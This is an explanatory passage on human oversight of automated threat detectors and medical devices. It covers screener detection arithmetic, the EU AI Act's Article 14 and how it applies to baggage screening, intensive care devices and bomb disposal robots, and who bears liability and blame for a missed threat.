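Suppose a regulator would require a detector that finds 90% of devices if no screener viewed the images, but accepts one that finds 75% because screeners should find most of what it misses. If they find only 18% of those, as in the 2022 experiment with devices in bags, the detector and screeners together find about 80%, even if screeners cannot overrule the detector's alarms. The screeners add 4.5 percentage points, which does not make up for the 15 the regulator gave up by expecting too much of them.

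Green's objection applies more strongly to some checks than to others. A screener who cannot dismiss the machine's alarms but also looks at images it did not flag can still find something it missed, and does harm mainly if others rely on the screener to catch more than they do. A screener who can dismiss alarms can directly reduce detection. Bainbridge's argument supports giving people work they can practise and evidence they can use, rather than having them only sign off on the machine's decision, which gives them neither.

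### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

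Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to review each decision. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could argue that testing, monitoring and the power to shut the system down amount to effective oversight. That argument would be harder to make if decisions took effect without anyone seeing them, because a person cannot override a particular output without seeing it.

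The Act treats the report's three settings differently:

| Use | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Baggage screening equipment | Not directly. The Act requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for AI in aviation security equipment. |
| AI in intensive care devices | Generally yes, if the device needs an outside body's approval under medical device law. A pump that only applies a fixed formula may not count as AI. |
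| Military bomb disposal robots and air defence | No. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. |
| Police bomb disposal robots | Not as a listed law enforcement use, though machinery rules may bring in some safety functions. |

The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. With either date, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these devices in December 2026. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the same indirect arrangement as aviation security.

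### Who answers for a missed threat

European aviation security law places duties on states, airports and airlines. Each state must name an authority to oversee security, and each airport must have a security programme and apply it. An airport that replaces a screener's visual check with software is therefore still responsible for applying its programme.

A software supplier may also be liable. The EU's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A detection rate far below the certified one might prove a defect, but a single missed bomb would not, since every detector misses some. In the United States, the SAFETY Act of 2002 allows the government to limit suppliers' liability for approved anti-terrorism technology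 if an attack occurs.

The blame people receive may not match their legal liability. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A screener who dismisses a true alarm after hundreds of false ones risks being blamed in this way. The screener made the last decision, but other people chose the alarm threshold, allowed screeners to dismiss alarms and set the pace of the queue.

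When software clears a bag without human review, no screener has seen the image, so none can be blamed for a missed threat. Investigators would have to ask who accepted the software's hit rate, who tested it on that kind of object and who approved its latest version. ICAO advises airports to define which decisions the machine makes and which people make, and to oversee that division. An airport that does so before introducing the software can name the person responsible for the hit rate, the testing and the approval. A hospital with a closed-loop pump needs a similar record of who set the pressure target, who checked the sensor's height and who chose the dose at which an alarm would sound.
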